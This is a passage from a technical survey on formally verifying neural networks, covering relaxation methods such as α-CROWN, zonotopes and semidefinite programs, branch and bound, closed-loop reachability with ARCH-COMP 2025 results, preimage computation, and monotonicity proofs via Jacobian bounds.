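If α = 0, this is x1 + x2, which reaches 2 at (1, 1). If α = 1, it is 1 − x1 + x2, which also reaches 2, at (0, 1). If α = 1/2, the x1 term disappears and the bound becomes x2 + 1/2, which is at most 1.5. For the lower bound on f, the upper line gives ReLU(z2) ≤ x1, so f ≥ x2 ≥ 0.

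The best slope depends on the rest of the network, so the ReLU alone may not be enough to determine it. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) measures a neuron's relaxation error by the area between the ReLU and its bounding lines. Here that area is 1 for every α, yet the upper bound varies from 1.5 to 2. α-CROWN, introduced in *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the bound. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the optimiser can stop at any time.

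The rules also require l and u for every hidden neuron. This method gets the tightest bounds by treating each neuron as an output and running the backward pass from there. The number of passes therefore grows with the number of neurons, and Fingerhut and colleagues estimate that the worst-case amount of computation grows about as fast as it does for zonotopes. Graphics processors can do the matrix operations in these passes quickly and in large batches, so in practice the method handles far larger networks than a linear-program solver can.

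### Approximate star sets

The exact star sets of the previous section split at every unstable ReLU. The approximate version keeps a single star and adds a coefficient y for the ReLU's output, with three linear constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ λ·(z − l).

These constraints describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. A linear program then finds the bounds on the output. In the example network, averaging the first two constraints gives y ≥ z/2, the same line that α-CROWN had to search for. The output bounds are again [0, 1.5].

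In general, for given values of l and u, the best choice of slopes gives the same bound as this linear program. However, Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can be tighter, because changing the slopes in early layers also improves l and u in later ones, while the linear program has to treat them as fixed.

The triangle still describes each ReLU separately, and on Hjort and Rezine's network it gives 1.5 as well. Bounds that involve several neurons at once can be tighter, but finding them for every group of neurons takes a lot of computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) computes them only for a small subset of neurons selected by a heuristic, and reports favourable results within the verifier Marabou.

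### Polynomial zonotopes

All the enclosures so far are convex, but the reachable set of a network with several outputs usually is not. A polynomial zonotope allows products and powers of the coefficients, so its sides can curve. Kochdumper and colleagues replace an unstable ReLU with a parabola that has its vertex at (l, 0) and passes through (u, u), then add an interval to cover the remaining error.

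For l = −1 and u = 1, the parabola is 0.25·z² + 0.5·z + 0.25. In the example network this equals x1², and the ReLU is never above it and at most 0.25 below it. So f lies between x2 + x1 − x1² and the same expression plus 0.25, which again gives [0, 1.5]. The error band is half as wide as that of the zonotope rule. On Hjort and Rezine's network, the polynomial zonotope contains no value above 1.25. However, finding the exact limits of such a set is hard. The quick rule that Kochdumper and colleagues use to estimate them gives an upper limit of 1.5, so some of the extra precision is lost when the set is converted to numerical bounds.

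Squaring also makes the description longer with every layer, so the program has to simplify it from time to time. For ACAS Xu, the aircraft networks from the previous section, Kochdumper and colleagues used parabolas only in the first two layers and straight lines after that. They also split the input set recursively. The method resolved five sample queries in 0.16 to 0.43 seconds each, and on some of them it was about as fast as the best competition tools of 2021 and 2022.

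### Semidefinite programs

Three quadratic constraints describe a ReLU exactly, without any need for l and u:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y·(z − y) ≥ 0.

The first two make the product in the third at most zero, so it must be zero, and y is either 0 or z. To prove a bound, a solver looks for non-negative weights that express the claim as a weighted sum of such constraints plus a sum of squares. This search is a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which the unknowns form a matrix whose quadratic form must never be negative. For the lower bound of the example network, with y = ReLU(z2), one solution is

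f = x2 + x1·(1 − x1) + y·(z2 − y) + (y − x1)².

Multiplying out confirms the identity. On the square no term on the right is ever negative, so f ≥ 0.

The constraints are exact for one ReLU, but the proof can still be loose for a network because they don't capture how the ReLUs relate to each other. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, reduce this looseness by adding constraints that couple the ReLUs in blocks of at most ten, since coupling all of them would take too much computation. They also enclose each hidden layer in a polytope, which gives tighter bounds on the neurons of the next layer.

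No finite set of quadratic constraints exactly describes tanh, a smooth activation function. Khalife and colleagues fit candidate constraints to sample points and then prove that each one holds over the interval from −20 to 20. Without the proof, a candidate could fail between the samples, which would make every bound that relied on it unsound. Across 27 network architectures, the bounds from the two standard constraints were 39% to 95% wider than those from the nine constraints that passed.

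So far, such programs have been proven exact only in narrow cases. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) proves that one relaxation of this type is exact, but only for networks that have a single hidden layer and meet certain restrictions on which neurons share inputs.

### Where the error comes from

Intervals lose precision even in affine layers, because they don't record which neurons depend on the same input. The other shapes carry these dependencies through affine layers and lose precision only at nonlinear ones. Each unstable ReLU contributes an error term, and the method lets these terms vary independently, although in the network a single input determines all of them. Errors from one layer also widen the gap between l and u in the next, which makes more ReLUs unstable and loosens the rule for each of them. Fingerhut and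 colleagues describe the error as accumulating with network depth and input set size.

Enclosures work better for robustness than for the properties considered here mainly because the input sets are smaller. The upper line of the triangle rises above the ReLU by as much as −u·l/(u − l), which is a quarter of the interval's width if the interval is centred on zero. Doubling the width doubles this gap. More importantly, most ReLUs are stable on a small box. In the example network, a box of radius 0.05 contains points on both sides of x1 = 0.5 only if its centre is within 0.05 of that line, which is true for one centre in ten. In all other boxes the network is linear and linear bounds are exact. On the full square, the second ReLU is unstable. Robustness checks use small boxes, while a controller's operating region or a lender's whole range of applicants is more like the full square. In a closed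 loop, the surplus outputs also feed into the next step.

The best method can also depend on the size of the input set. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) bounds a different quantity, the change in a network's output when its numbers are stored at lower precision. It compares DRA-Sym, an existing tool, with constrained zonotopes, which are zonotopes with extra linear conditions on their coefficients. Constrained zonotopes were faster and gave tighter bounds for inputs within a radius of 6, but DRA-Sym did better on both measures at the largest radius, 26.

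### Branch and bound

If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately. The verifier discards the cases it proves safe, splits the others again, and stops when none are left or when it finds a counterexample. It can split either the input set or the ReLUs.

Splitting the input set makes even intervals useful. To prove f < 1.61 for the example network, we can first halve the square at x1 = 0.5. This proves the claim on the left half, where the second ReLU is off and the upper bound is 1.5. In the right half, a piece that starts at x1 = a and has width w gets the upper bound 2 − a + w. Three more halvings leave pieces that start at 0.5, 0.5625, 0.625 and 0.75, and all four satisfy the bound, so five boxes are enough. But if the claim is f ≤ 1.5, which is also true, the splitting never ends,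 because the piece that starts at 0.5 gets a bound of 1.5 + w however small w is. Linear bounds need only the first split, because the network is then linear on each half.

Linear bounds can also stay too loose to prove a property, however often the input box is halved. In Hjort and Rezine's network, the ReLU switches between inactive and active along the diagonal y = x. However small the box around the corner (1, 1) becomes, the diagonal still crosses it, so the ReLU stays unstable and the upper bound stays slightly above 1. Repeated halving can therefore prove that the output is below 1.01, but never that it is at most 1. Hjort and Rezine cut along the diagonal instead and need only two pieces. In 94% of cases on ACAS Xu, their program needed fewer pieces than ReluVal, an older tool that halves one input at a time. In one case it needed 64 instead of 33,000. But it was faster in only 12%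 of cases, because finding each cut requires solving linear programs.

The choice of input to split also matters. Li and colleagues describe a common rule that multiplies each input's coefficient in the linear bound by the width of that input's interval, then halves the input with the largest product. α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. Splitting inputs works well for controllers with a handful of inputs, but for an image with 784 pixels, halving every input once would give 2^784 boxes.

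Tools for such networks split on ReLUs instead. One case adds the condition z ≥ 0 and the other z < 0, and the ReLU is linear in both. With n unstable ReLUs there are at most 2^n cases, however many inputs the network has. Once every ReLU is fixed, each case is a linear problem with an exact answer. Splitting therefore makes an incomplete bounding method complete, provided the method takes the split conditions into account.

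Plain linear bound propagation ignores the conditions that splitting a ReLU places on the inputs. In the example network, when the second ReLU is off, f = x1 + x2. The condition x1 ≤ 0.5 should limit f to 1.5, but the method maximises over the whole square and returns 2. In the other case, f = 1 − x1 + x2, and the method again returns 2. No ReLU is left to split, so the verifier cannot prove f < 1.6. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with such bounds is incomplete for this reason. When their program cannot settle a case this way, it passes the case to a linear-program solver, which respects the conditions.

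β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) presented in *Beta-CROWN*, removes most of the need for that solver. It adds each split condition to the bound with a weight β ≥ 0. In the first case 1 − 2·x1 is never negative, so

f ≤ x1 + x2 + β·(1 − 2·x1).

At β = 1/2 this is x2 + 1/2, which is at most 1.5. The second case works the same way with 2·x1 − 1. As with the slopes, any non-negative β gives a sound bound, and we can use gradient steps to find a good one.

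Computing quick, loose bounds for many cases is usually faster than computing tight bounds for a few. Xu and colleagues tested their method on networks that classify small colour images. On the easiest of their benchmarks, it needed 2,589 branches on average, while an earlier method based on linear programs needed 585. But the new method took 12 seconds and the earlier one took 523. Part of that speedup comes from the graphics processor, which the linear programs could not use.

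When a bound is too loose to prove a property on the whole input set, *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) discards the part of the set where the bound does prove it. Suppose we want to prove f < 1.6 and have only the loose bound f ≤ x1 + x2. A counterexample would need x1 + x2 ≥ 1.6, so both inputs would have to be at least 0.6. On that smaller box the second ReLU is always on, so f = 1 − x1 + x2, which is at most 1.4. This completes the proof without any split. In some of the paper's tests, this clipping removed 96% of the cases that branch and bound would otherwise have processed. The method is part of the version of α,β-CROWN that won VNN-COMP 2025.

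The worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of unstable ReLUs. In practice, the user sets a time limit, and the verifier returns "unknown" if time runs out.

### Tightness and run time compared

Khalife and colleagues compared their semidefinite programs with three established tools: CORA for zonotopes, NNV for approximate star sets and α-CROWN for linear bounds. None of the methods could use splitting, so the results reflect the shapes themselves. One test used ACAS Xu with the input set of property 1, which limits the first output to 1,500.

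| Method | Average width of the first output's interval | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes (CORA) | 5,241.5 | 0.16 s per network |
| Linear bounds (α-CROWN) | 373.3 | 3.1 s per network |
| Approximate star sets (NNV) | 332.0 | 5.9 s per network |
| Semidefinite, separate ReLUs | 182.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
| Semidefinite, coupled ReLUs | 128.2 | 239 s per bound |
| Semidefinite, coupled ReLUs and tighter neuron bounds | 93.1 | 258 s per bound |

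The times in the lower half are for a single bound, and a network with five outputs needs ten. The tightest method therefore takes about 43 minutes of solver time per network, plus the time to tighten the neuron bounds. Its intervals are a quarter as wide as those α-CROWN finds in three seconds.

The other test used tanh networks with random weights, 100 for each of the 27 architectures. The zonotopes' intervals were only 10% to 36% wider than the semidefinite program's, while the star sets' were 36% to 104% wider. α-CROWN was tighter than the semidefinite program on average for layers of 16 neurons, but looser for every architecture with layers of 64. On the largest networks, the semidefinite program took 378 seconds, the star sets and α-CROWN about 22 seconds each, and the zonotopes 0.12 seconds. α-CROWN ran on a graphics processor and the others on a desktop computer, so small differences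 in time mean little. The ranking evidently depends on the activation function and the width of the layers, so the poor result for zonotopes on ACAS Xu does not show that they perform poorly in general.

Forbidding splits also favours the slow methods. In the 43 minutes that the tightest semidefinite program takes, a fast method could bound a very large number of smaller cases. Wang and colleagues tested this trade-off in robustness verification by stopping branch and bound early, and verified more images than a leading semidefinite method in about a thousandth of the time. Khalife and colleagues accept that α,β-CROWN can find tighter or even exact sets given time to split. They suggest running the semidefinite program once, before any splitting, and reusing its neuron bounds, which remain valid in every case that follows. Supplying these bounds to α-CROWN made its intervals on ACAS Xu about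 a third narrower.

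## Reachable sets of systems that a network controls

The proofs about collision avoidance networks in the earlier sections each cover a single decision, but keeping two aircraft apart takes many decisions in a row. At each step, a verifier therefore has to propagate a set of states through the network and then through the aircraft dynamics. Each step starts from the enclosure that the previous step produced, so an error that is harmless in a single step can make a ten-step proof fail.

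### The loop and its specification

Engineers call the controlled system, such as an aircraft or a robot, the plant. Its state x(t) lists the quantities that matter at step t, for example positions and speeds. The network π reads the state and returns a control input, and the plant moves to its next state:

x(t+1) = g(x(t), π(x(t))).

The function g describes the physics. The network's output changes the state it reads next, so the network and plant form a closed loop. Many plants follow differential equations instead of a step-by-step rule. In that case, the controller usually reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output constant in between, which engineers call sample-and-hold.

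A reach-avoid specification consists of a set of initial states, a goal set, an avoid set and a number of steps T. Every trajectory from the initial set must enter the goal set within T steps and must never enter the avoid set. Enclosures of the states at each step can prove both requirements. If no enclosure touches the avoid set, the loop is safe up to step T. If one of the enclosures lies inside the goal set, every trajectory has entered the goal set by that step.

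### How the error grows

In a simple example, the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + u, and a network computes u = −x/2, for instance as ReLU(−x/2) − ReLU(x/2). The initial set is [1, 2]. Every step halves the state, so the true reachable sets are [0.5, 1] after one step and [0.25, 0.5] after two. The closed loop therefore satisfies a specification that requires the state to enter [0, 0.6] within two steps and never be negative.

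A verifier that treats x and u as independent cannot prove either. For x in [1, 2], the network's exact output range is [−1, −0.5], but adding the two intervals gives [0, 1.5]. The lower limit combines x = 1 with u = −1, which the network outputs only at x = 2. In the second step, u lies in [−0.75, 0] and the sum lies in [−0.75, 1.5]. This interval contains negative states and states far above 0.6.

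| Step | True set | Enclosure with x and u independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] |
| 3 | [0.125, 0.25] | [−1.5, 1.875] |

The true width halves at each step, while the width of the enclosure grows by half. After ten steps the true set is about 0.001 wide and the enclosure almost 58. The extra states also make the network harder to analyse. On the true states x is always positive, so both ReLUs are stable. After step 2 the enclosure contains both positive and negative x, so both ReLUs are unstable. A method that relaxes unstable ReLUs then adds more error.

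### Keeping state and control linked

We can avoid this growth by writing x and u in terms of the same variable. Let the initial state be x = 1.5 + 0.5·e with e between −1 and 1, as in a zonotope. Then u = −0.75 − 0.25·e, and the next state is 0.75 + 0.25·e, whose range is exactly [0.5, 1]. One more step gives 0.375 + 0.125·e, which is also exact.

Most plants are nonlinear. In a simple model of a car, for example, the position changes at a rate equal to the speed times the cosine of the heading. A Taylor model represents such a quantity as a polynomial in the initial state variables, plus an interval that covers the remaining error. For e between −0.5 and 0.5, for instance, sin(e) equals e − e³/6 to within 0.0003. The polynomial records how the quantity depends on the initial state at each step, so only the small interval can grow in the way the table shows. A verifier can treat the gap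 between the upper and lower bounds on the network's output in the same way.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five tools for closed loops. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach computes linear bounds on the network and inserts them symbolically into Taylor models of the plant. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. NNV uses star sets for the network and calls CORA when the plant is nonlinear. immrax combines linear bounds on the network with interval analysis or polytopes.

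A verifier can also bound the controller and the plant as one function. Li and colleagues do this with α,β-CROWN, which accepts any function written as a graph of simple operations. The user puts the plant's equations and the network into the same graph, and the program bounds g(x, π(x)) as a single network. In the example, the program replaces u with −x/2 in x + u and gets x/2, whose range on [1, 2] is [0.5, 1].

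Doing this one step at a time still loses information when there are several state variables, because a box does not capture how they relate. For example, the map (x, y) → (x + y, −y) returns every point to its starting place after two steps. From the unit square, the first step gives the box [0, 2] × [−1, 0], and the second gives [−1, 2] × [0, 1], three times the area of the true set. Bounding both steps as one function gives the unit square exactly. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) calls the stepwise method concrete and the joint method symbolic. Its symbolic analysis encodes several copies of the network and the plant in one mixed-integer program. The program grows with every step it covers, so the analysis covers at most ten steps at a time and then starts again from the resulting box.

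The third remedy is to split the initial set. If we cut [1, 2] into ten pieces of width 0.1 and still treat x and u as independent, the ten enclosures together cover [0.45, 1.05] after one step, close to the true [0.5, 1]. But the width of each enclosure still grows by half at every step. To keep the same accuracy after t steps, we need about 1.5^t times as many pieces, and with several state variables, the number of pieces can grow by that factor for each variable. All five tools split some initial sets. NNV split the initial set of a pendulum with two state variables into 1,400 regions, while CROWN-Reach solved the same problem in 0.6 seconds.

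### Competition results for neural controllers

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of tools that verify dynamical systems. Its organisers do not rank the participants. The 2025 category for neural controllers had 12 benchmarks with 23 instances in total. CORA and CROWN-Reach each settled 21 of them, by a proof or a counterexample, although CORA settled one only for a smaller initial set. JuliaReach and NNV settled 15 each. immrax reported six results, for a slightly different version of the problem.

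All tools ran on the same server. The table gives their times in seconds for some instances, and a dash means the tool did not settle the instance.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, lead car brakes | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 26.8 |
| Cart with rotating weight, ReLU controller | 9.7 | 2.8 | 232 | 25.0 |
| Car model (Unicycle) | 8.1 | 10.1 | 16.3 | – |
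| Double pendulum, less robust controller | – | 66.7 | 2,399 | – |
| Quadrotor | 30.4 | 3,485 | – | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | 423 | 129 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.0 | 20.9 | 5.2 | 405 |
| Spacecraft docking | – | – | – | – |
| Pole on a cart | 241 (smaller set) | – | – | – |

No tool is best on every problem. On the quadrotor, CORA needed half a minute, whereas CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach succeeded after splitting the set into 225 parts, and CORA did not succeed. The controller's training can matter as much as the choice of tool. The two navigation controllers steer the same robot past the same obstacle, but the second was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the second controller about 200 times faster than the first, and JuliaReach and NNV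 could verify only the second.

The pole on a cart is hard to verify, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute to its frequent control steps. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, which makes 500 decisions, compared with 50 for cruise control. CORA's proof covers an initial set with 40% of the required width in each of four dimensions, or less than 3% of the volume. Spacecraft docking has only 40 steps and nearly linear physics, but its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance to the target, and the problem remained unsolved for another year. JuliaReach could prove it after halving the range of initial speeds.

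VerticalCAS is a closed-loop benchmark related to the aircraft networks from earlier sections. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and descends towards it, and the vertical distance has to stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and NNV agree on all eight instances: three are safe and five are not. In four of the unsafe instances, the aircraft descends at 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second, and no advisory from the networks could prevent the violation. Some initial states lead to a distance below 100 feet after two seconds even with the strongest upward acceleration that the benchmark allows, a third of gravity. In the fifth, the aircraft descends at 22.5 feet per second, and the result depends on how the pilot follows the advisory. The distance stays above 100 feet with the middle one of the permitted accelerations, but can fall below it with the worst.

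A counterexample for a closed loop needs more care than one for a single network, because a simulation of a differential equation is only approximate. CORA first runs random simulations. If one violates the specification, CORA repeats that run with enclosures to confirm the violation.

immrax differed from the other tools on two benchmarks, the single pendulum and attitude control (turning a rigid body). It supports only controllers that react continuously, so it verified each loop without sample-and-hold. This can change the answer. Let the plant be dx/dt = u with u = −x/2 and an initial state in [1, 2], and require that x be at most 1 after one second. A controller that reads x once and holds its output halves the state, so the requirement holds. A continuous controller weakens its output as x falls, which leaves about 0.61·x after one second, or 1.21 for x = 2, so the requirement fails.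 In the same way, immrax found a pendulum trajectory that reaches the safe range too late, while the other tools proved that the sampled controller always gets there in time. Both results can be right, because they concern different systems. On attitude control the competition report contradicts itself. Its table and discussion list a violation, but the paragraph on immrax describes a successful proof.

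The competition also shows how far closed-loop verification lags behind the verification of single networks. No controller has more than a thousand neurons or 12 inputs. The organisers reused the 2024 benchmarks, and the returning tools settled only one more instance than the year before.

### Properties without a time limit

A proof over T steps does not cover step T + 1. Control engineers can often address this with a Lyapunov function, a function V that is zero at the desired resting state and positive everywhere else. If every step from a state x other than the resting state lowers V, meaning V(g(x, π(x))) < V(x), throughout a suitable region, then trajectories that start close enough to the resting state converge to it. V(x) = x² works in the scalar example because one step reduces it to x²/4.

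This condition compares two numbers at a single state, so a verifier can check it over a whole region without following any trajectory. Li and colleagues put the plant, the controller and V (which may be a second network) into one graph and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference. The strict inequality becomes an equality at the resting state, so they allow a tolerance of one millionth there. Barrier functions, which prove that a loop never enters an unsafe set, require the same kind of check. The hard part is then finding V, and a failed check may only mean that this V was a poor choice.

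### Working backwards from an output

So far the analysis has started from the inputs, but one can also start from an output and find the inputs that lead to it, called its preimage. For the example network f(x1, x2) = x2 + min(x1, 1 − x1), suppose that outputs of 1.25 or more are unsafe. The unsafe inputs satisfy x1 + x2 ≥ 1.25 in the left half of the square and x2 + 1 − x1 ≥ 1.25 in the right half. Together they form a triangle with corners (0.25, 1), (0.75, 1) and (0.5, 0.75).

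The triangle has an area of 1/16, so an input drawn uniformly from the square has a 1 in 16 chance of being unsafe. A range analysis would show only that f can reach 1.5. From the preimage, an engineer can also see where the unsafe inputs are and whether the system will ever encounter them.

The exact preimage, like the exact reachable set, can have exponentially many pieces, so most methods approximate it from one or both sides. An outer approximation contains the whole preimage, and an inner approximation lies within it. If the outputs are unsafe, every input outside the outer approximation is safe, and every input in the inner approximation is unsafe. If the outputs are the goal, every input in the inner approximation reaches it. Inputs in the outer approximation but not the inner one remain undecided.

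Linear bounds provide both inner and outer approximations. On the unit square, the upper bound f ≤ x2 + 0.5 from the previous section shows that f can reach 1.25 only if x2 ≥ 0.75. This strip is an outer approximation four times as large as the triangle. The lower bound f ≥ x2 never reaches 1.25, so it gives an empty inner set. Splitting the square can give a nonempty inner set. If x1 lies between 0.375 and 0.625, the same rule for the second ReLU gives f ≥ x2 + 0.375, which is at least 1.25 whenever x2 ≥ 0.875. The resulting box fills half of the triangle. Splitting the square at x1 = 0.5 instead makes the network linear on each side, so the inner and outer sets both equal the triangle.

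In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) compute both approximations in one run, for networks that use polynomials instead of ReLUs. They write each polynomial in Bernstein form, as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions. The polynomial's values lie between the smallest and the largest weight, so the program obtains bounds without searching for its extremes. It combines these bounds with branch and bound, splitting either along an input or by the value of a neuron. With many inputs, a neuron's value rarely leaves a narrow band around its average. The program therefore separates this band from the rare values on either side, and needs at most 2p + 1 cases for p neurons, instead of the 3^p that separate splits would need.

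The program was tested on image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters. Each test used a small box of inputs around an image and a target set of outputs, chosen so that about half of the inputs in the box produced outputs in the target set. For a network with two layers of 100 neurons that reads handwritten digits, the inner set covered about 85% of the true preimage after six seconds. For the largest network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the inner set covered between 2% and 48%, depending on the training method. An older method based on CROWN, given about as much time, found no inner set in any of the 108 runs, and in 105 of them its outer set was the entire box.

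This baseline is weak. Albool and Shoukry had to adapt it to polynomial activations and add the inner set themselves. They did not run the two leading preimage tools, INVPROP and PREMAP, because both work on ReLU networks. INVPROP computes only outer approximations, while PREMAP computes inner and outer approximations in separate runs. The results therefore show that preimages of large networks can be computed if the designer is free to choose the activation function, but they do not show how the program compares with the best tools for ReLU networks.

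### Backward reachable sets

In a closed loop, the backward reachable set contains the states from which the loop enters a target after a given number of steps. In the scalar example, let the states from 0.4 to 0.45 be unsafe. The loop reaches them in one step from states between 0.8 and 0.9, and in two steps from states between 1.6 and 1.8. The initial set [1, 2] contains the second range, so the loop is unsafe for exactly the starting points in that range. A drawback is that when a loop shrinks sets as it runs forward, computing backward enlarges them, along with any excess in an outer approximation. In this example, both double at each backward step.

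When disturbances such as wind affect the loop, a verifier also needs to distinguish the states that must reach a target from those that may reach it. Suppose the loop is x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + w, where w can be anything between −0.1 and 0.1, and the target is [0.3, 0.7]. The loop must hit the target from any state between 0.8 and 1.2, whatever w is, and may hit it from any state between 0.4 and 1.6, depending on w. A sound proof that the loop reaches a goal needs an inner approximation of the states that must reach it, while a sound proof that it avoids a danger needs an outer approximation of the states that may reach the danger.

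Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute both forward and backward reachable sets from a single set, which contains every pair of a state and the state that follows from it after t steps. The second entries of the pairs that start in the initial set form the forward reachable set, and the first entries of the pairs that end in the target form the backward one. They store the pairs as a hybrid zonotope, which is a zonotope with linear constraints in which some coefficients can only be −1 or 1. This can represent a ReLU exactly. To limit the set's size, the user chooses how many unstable ReLUs to represent exactly, and the program relaxes the others to triangles, starting with the smallest.

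They still recommend the forward direction for most safety proofs. A forward analysis starts from the initial set, which is usually small, while a backward analysis has to start from the whole region where the system might operate. The backward set becomes useful when the proof fails, because it contains the starting states of all unsafe trajectories. Their demonstration is small. It has two carts joined by springs, with four state variables and five steps, and the last step involves nine unstable ReLUs.

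BernBRS can handle longer sequences by merging the controller and a linear plant into one deep network. Albool and Shoukry applied it to HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. The robot fell in 8 of 50 test runs, and for five of these runs they computed which earlier states lead to a fall. Going back 20 steps, or one second, produced a network with 40 layers. The guarantees hold only for a linear approximation of the simulator's physics along the recorded path. In that approximation, some state variables reached physically impossible values of around a million, so the certified sets for the longer sequences describe the approximation better than they describe the robot.

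### Combining both directions

Forward and backward analyses both lose accuracy with every step. FABRIC, the strategy of Akinwande and colleagues, shortens both by running most steps forwards from the initial set and the last few backwards from the goal or the avoid set. If the final forward enclosure lies inside an inner approximation of the states that are guaranteed to reach the goal, the system reaches it. The system stays out of the avoid set if no forward enclosure intersects that set and the last one also doesn't intersect any outer approximation computed backwards from it.

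In the scalar example, suppose the goal is [0.1, 0.3] at step 3. One step back from the goal gives [0.2, 0.6]. Two steps forward from [1, 2] give [0.25, 0.5], which lies inside [0.2, 0.6], so the proof is complete. The proof would still hold if the forward enclosure extended up to 0.05 lower and 0.1 higher.

The strategy depends on good backward sets. For outer approximations, the program starts with the entire operating region and computes a box that contains all states that may reach the target. It then uses this box as the new region, which tightens its bounds on the plant and the network, and repeats this until the box hardly shrinks. For inner approximations, the most successful variant samples points from the outer set, keeps those whose next states certainly lie in the target, and fits a box among them. Sampling doesn't guarantee that the points in between also reach the target, so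 a forward analysis of the whole box has to confirm the result.

Over five backward steps, the outer sets for the Unicycle car model were about 40 times smaller than those of HyBReach-MILP, the best earlier tool for nonlinear plants. For attitude control, which has six state variables, they were more than 2,900 times smaller. The new method was also faster on both systems. Part of the difference comes from a limit of 900 seconds per solver call, which HyBReach-MILP often exceeded. The inner sets improved less evenly. BURNS, the only earlier tool for computing them, found larger sets than the new method on the cart with a rotating weight but none on the two harder systems.

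Akinwande and colleagues then compared the combined strategy with their own forward method, using three sizes of network for each system. These are the times in seconds for the largest networks:

| System | Steps forwards + backwards | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, avoid set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
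| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

For a single property on the Unicycle model, FABRIC was up to 7.6 times faster. But FABRIC needs a separate run for each property, while one forward run settles both. For both properties together, FABRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times faster on Unicycle, depending on the size of the network, but took about twice as long on attitude control. On the cart, the backward analysis took far more time than it saved. The user has to choose how many steps to run in each direction, and the paper leaves the best choice to future work.

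The forward method in this comparison is also slow by the standards of the competition, where CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified their version of the Unicycle benchmark in 8 to 16 seconds. The times are not directly comparable because the controllers, the treatment of time and the computers differ, but they suggest that backward steps mainly help methods that solve mixed-integer programs, whose forward steps are slow. Nobody has yet shown a similar gain for the faster tools.

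## Proving monotonicity from the signs of derivatives

Monotonicity is defined by comparing the outputs at two inputs, but derivatives let a verifier consider one input at a time. If the output's slope in x1 is non-negative at every point, raising x1 never lowers the output. The verifier can therefore prove monotonicity by bounding this slope over the whole input set, much as it bounds the output.

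### The derivative criterion

Let f be a smooth function with one output on a box. It is monotone in input i exactly when

∂f/∂x_i ≥ 0 at every point of the box.

If raising x_i never lowers the output, the derivative with respect to x_i is never negative. Conversely, if that derivative is never negative, raising x_i never lowers the output, because the output changes by the integral of the derivative along the segment between the two points. This argument requires the segment to stay inside the domain, which a box guarantees. If the domain has a gap, the output could be lower on the far side even though the derivative is non-negative throughout the domain.

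A ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks, where a ReLU switches between on and off. This doesn't invalidate the criterion, which only has to hold almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of zero volume, because the kinks have zero volume. If the segment between two points runs along a kink, we can shift it slightly to the side. The inequality holds on the shifted segment and, because the output is continuous, also on the original one.

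*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes the kinks by using the generalised derivative, also called the Clarke Jacobian. At a kink, the generalised derivative contains every limit of the ordinary derivatives at nearby points and all values in between. For a ReLU, it is 0 for negative inputs, 1 for positive inputs and the whole interval [0, 1] at zero. In the example network, the slope in x1 is 1 to the left of the line x1 = 0.5 and −1 to the right, so the generalised derivative in x1 on the line is [−1, 1].

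### Bounding a product of matrices

The Jacobian of a network is the matrix of all its partial derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. By the chain rule, a network with H weight matrices has the Jacobian

J = W_H · D_(H−1) · W_(H−1) · … · D_1 · W_1.

Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every ReLU that is off. The biases affect J only by helping to determine which ReLUs are on. When the matrices are multiplied out, each entry of J is a sum over all paths from one input to one output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its ReLUs are on, and 0 otherwise.

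For the example network, W_1 has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 0), and W_2 is (1, −1). With d1 and d2 for the states of the two ReLUs, the Jacobian is

J = (d1 − 2·d2, d1).

The weights are fixed after training, so only the ReLU states can vary. A verifier first bounds the input of every ReLU over the box, using any of the enclosures described earlier. It then marks each ReLU as on (d = 1), off (d = 0) or undecided (d between 0 and 1), and multiplies the matrices using interval arithmetic to bound the derivatives. In the example, the first ReLU is on over the whole square and the second is undecided. The derivative in x2 is therefore 1, so the network is monotone in x2. The derivative in x1 is 1 − 2·d2, which lies in [−1, 1], so this bound doesn't determine whether the network is monotone in x1.

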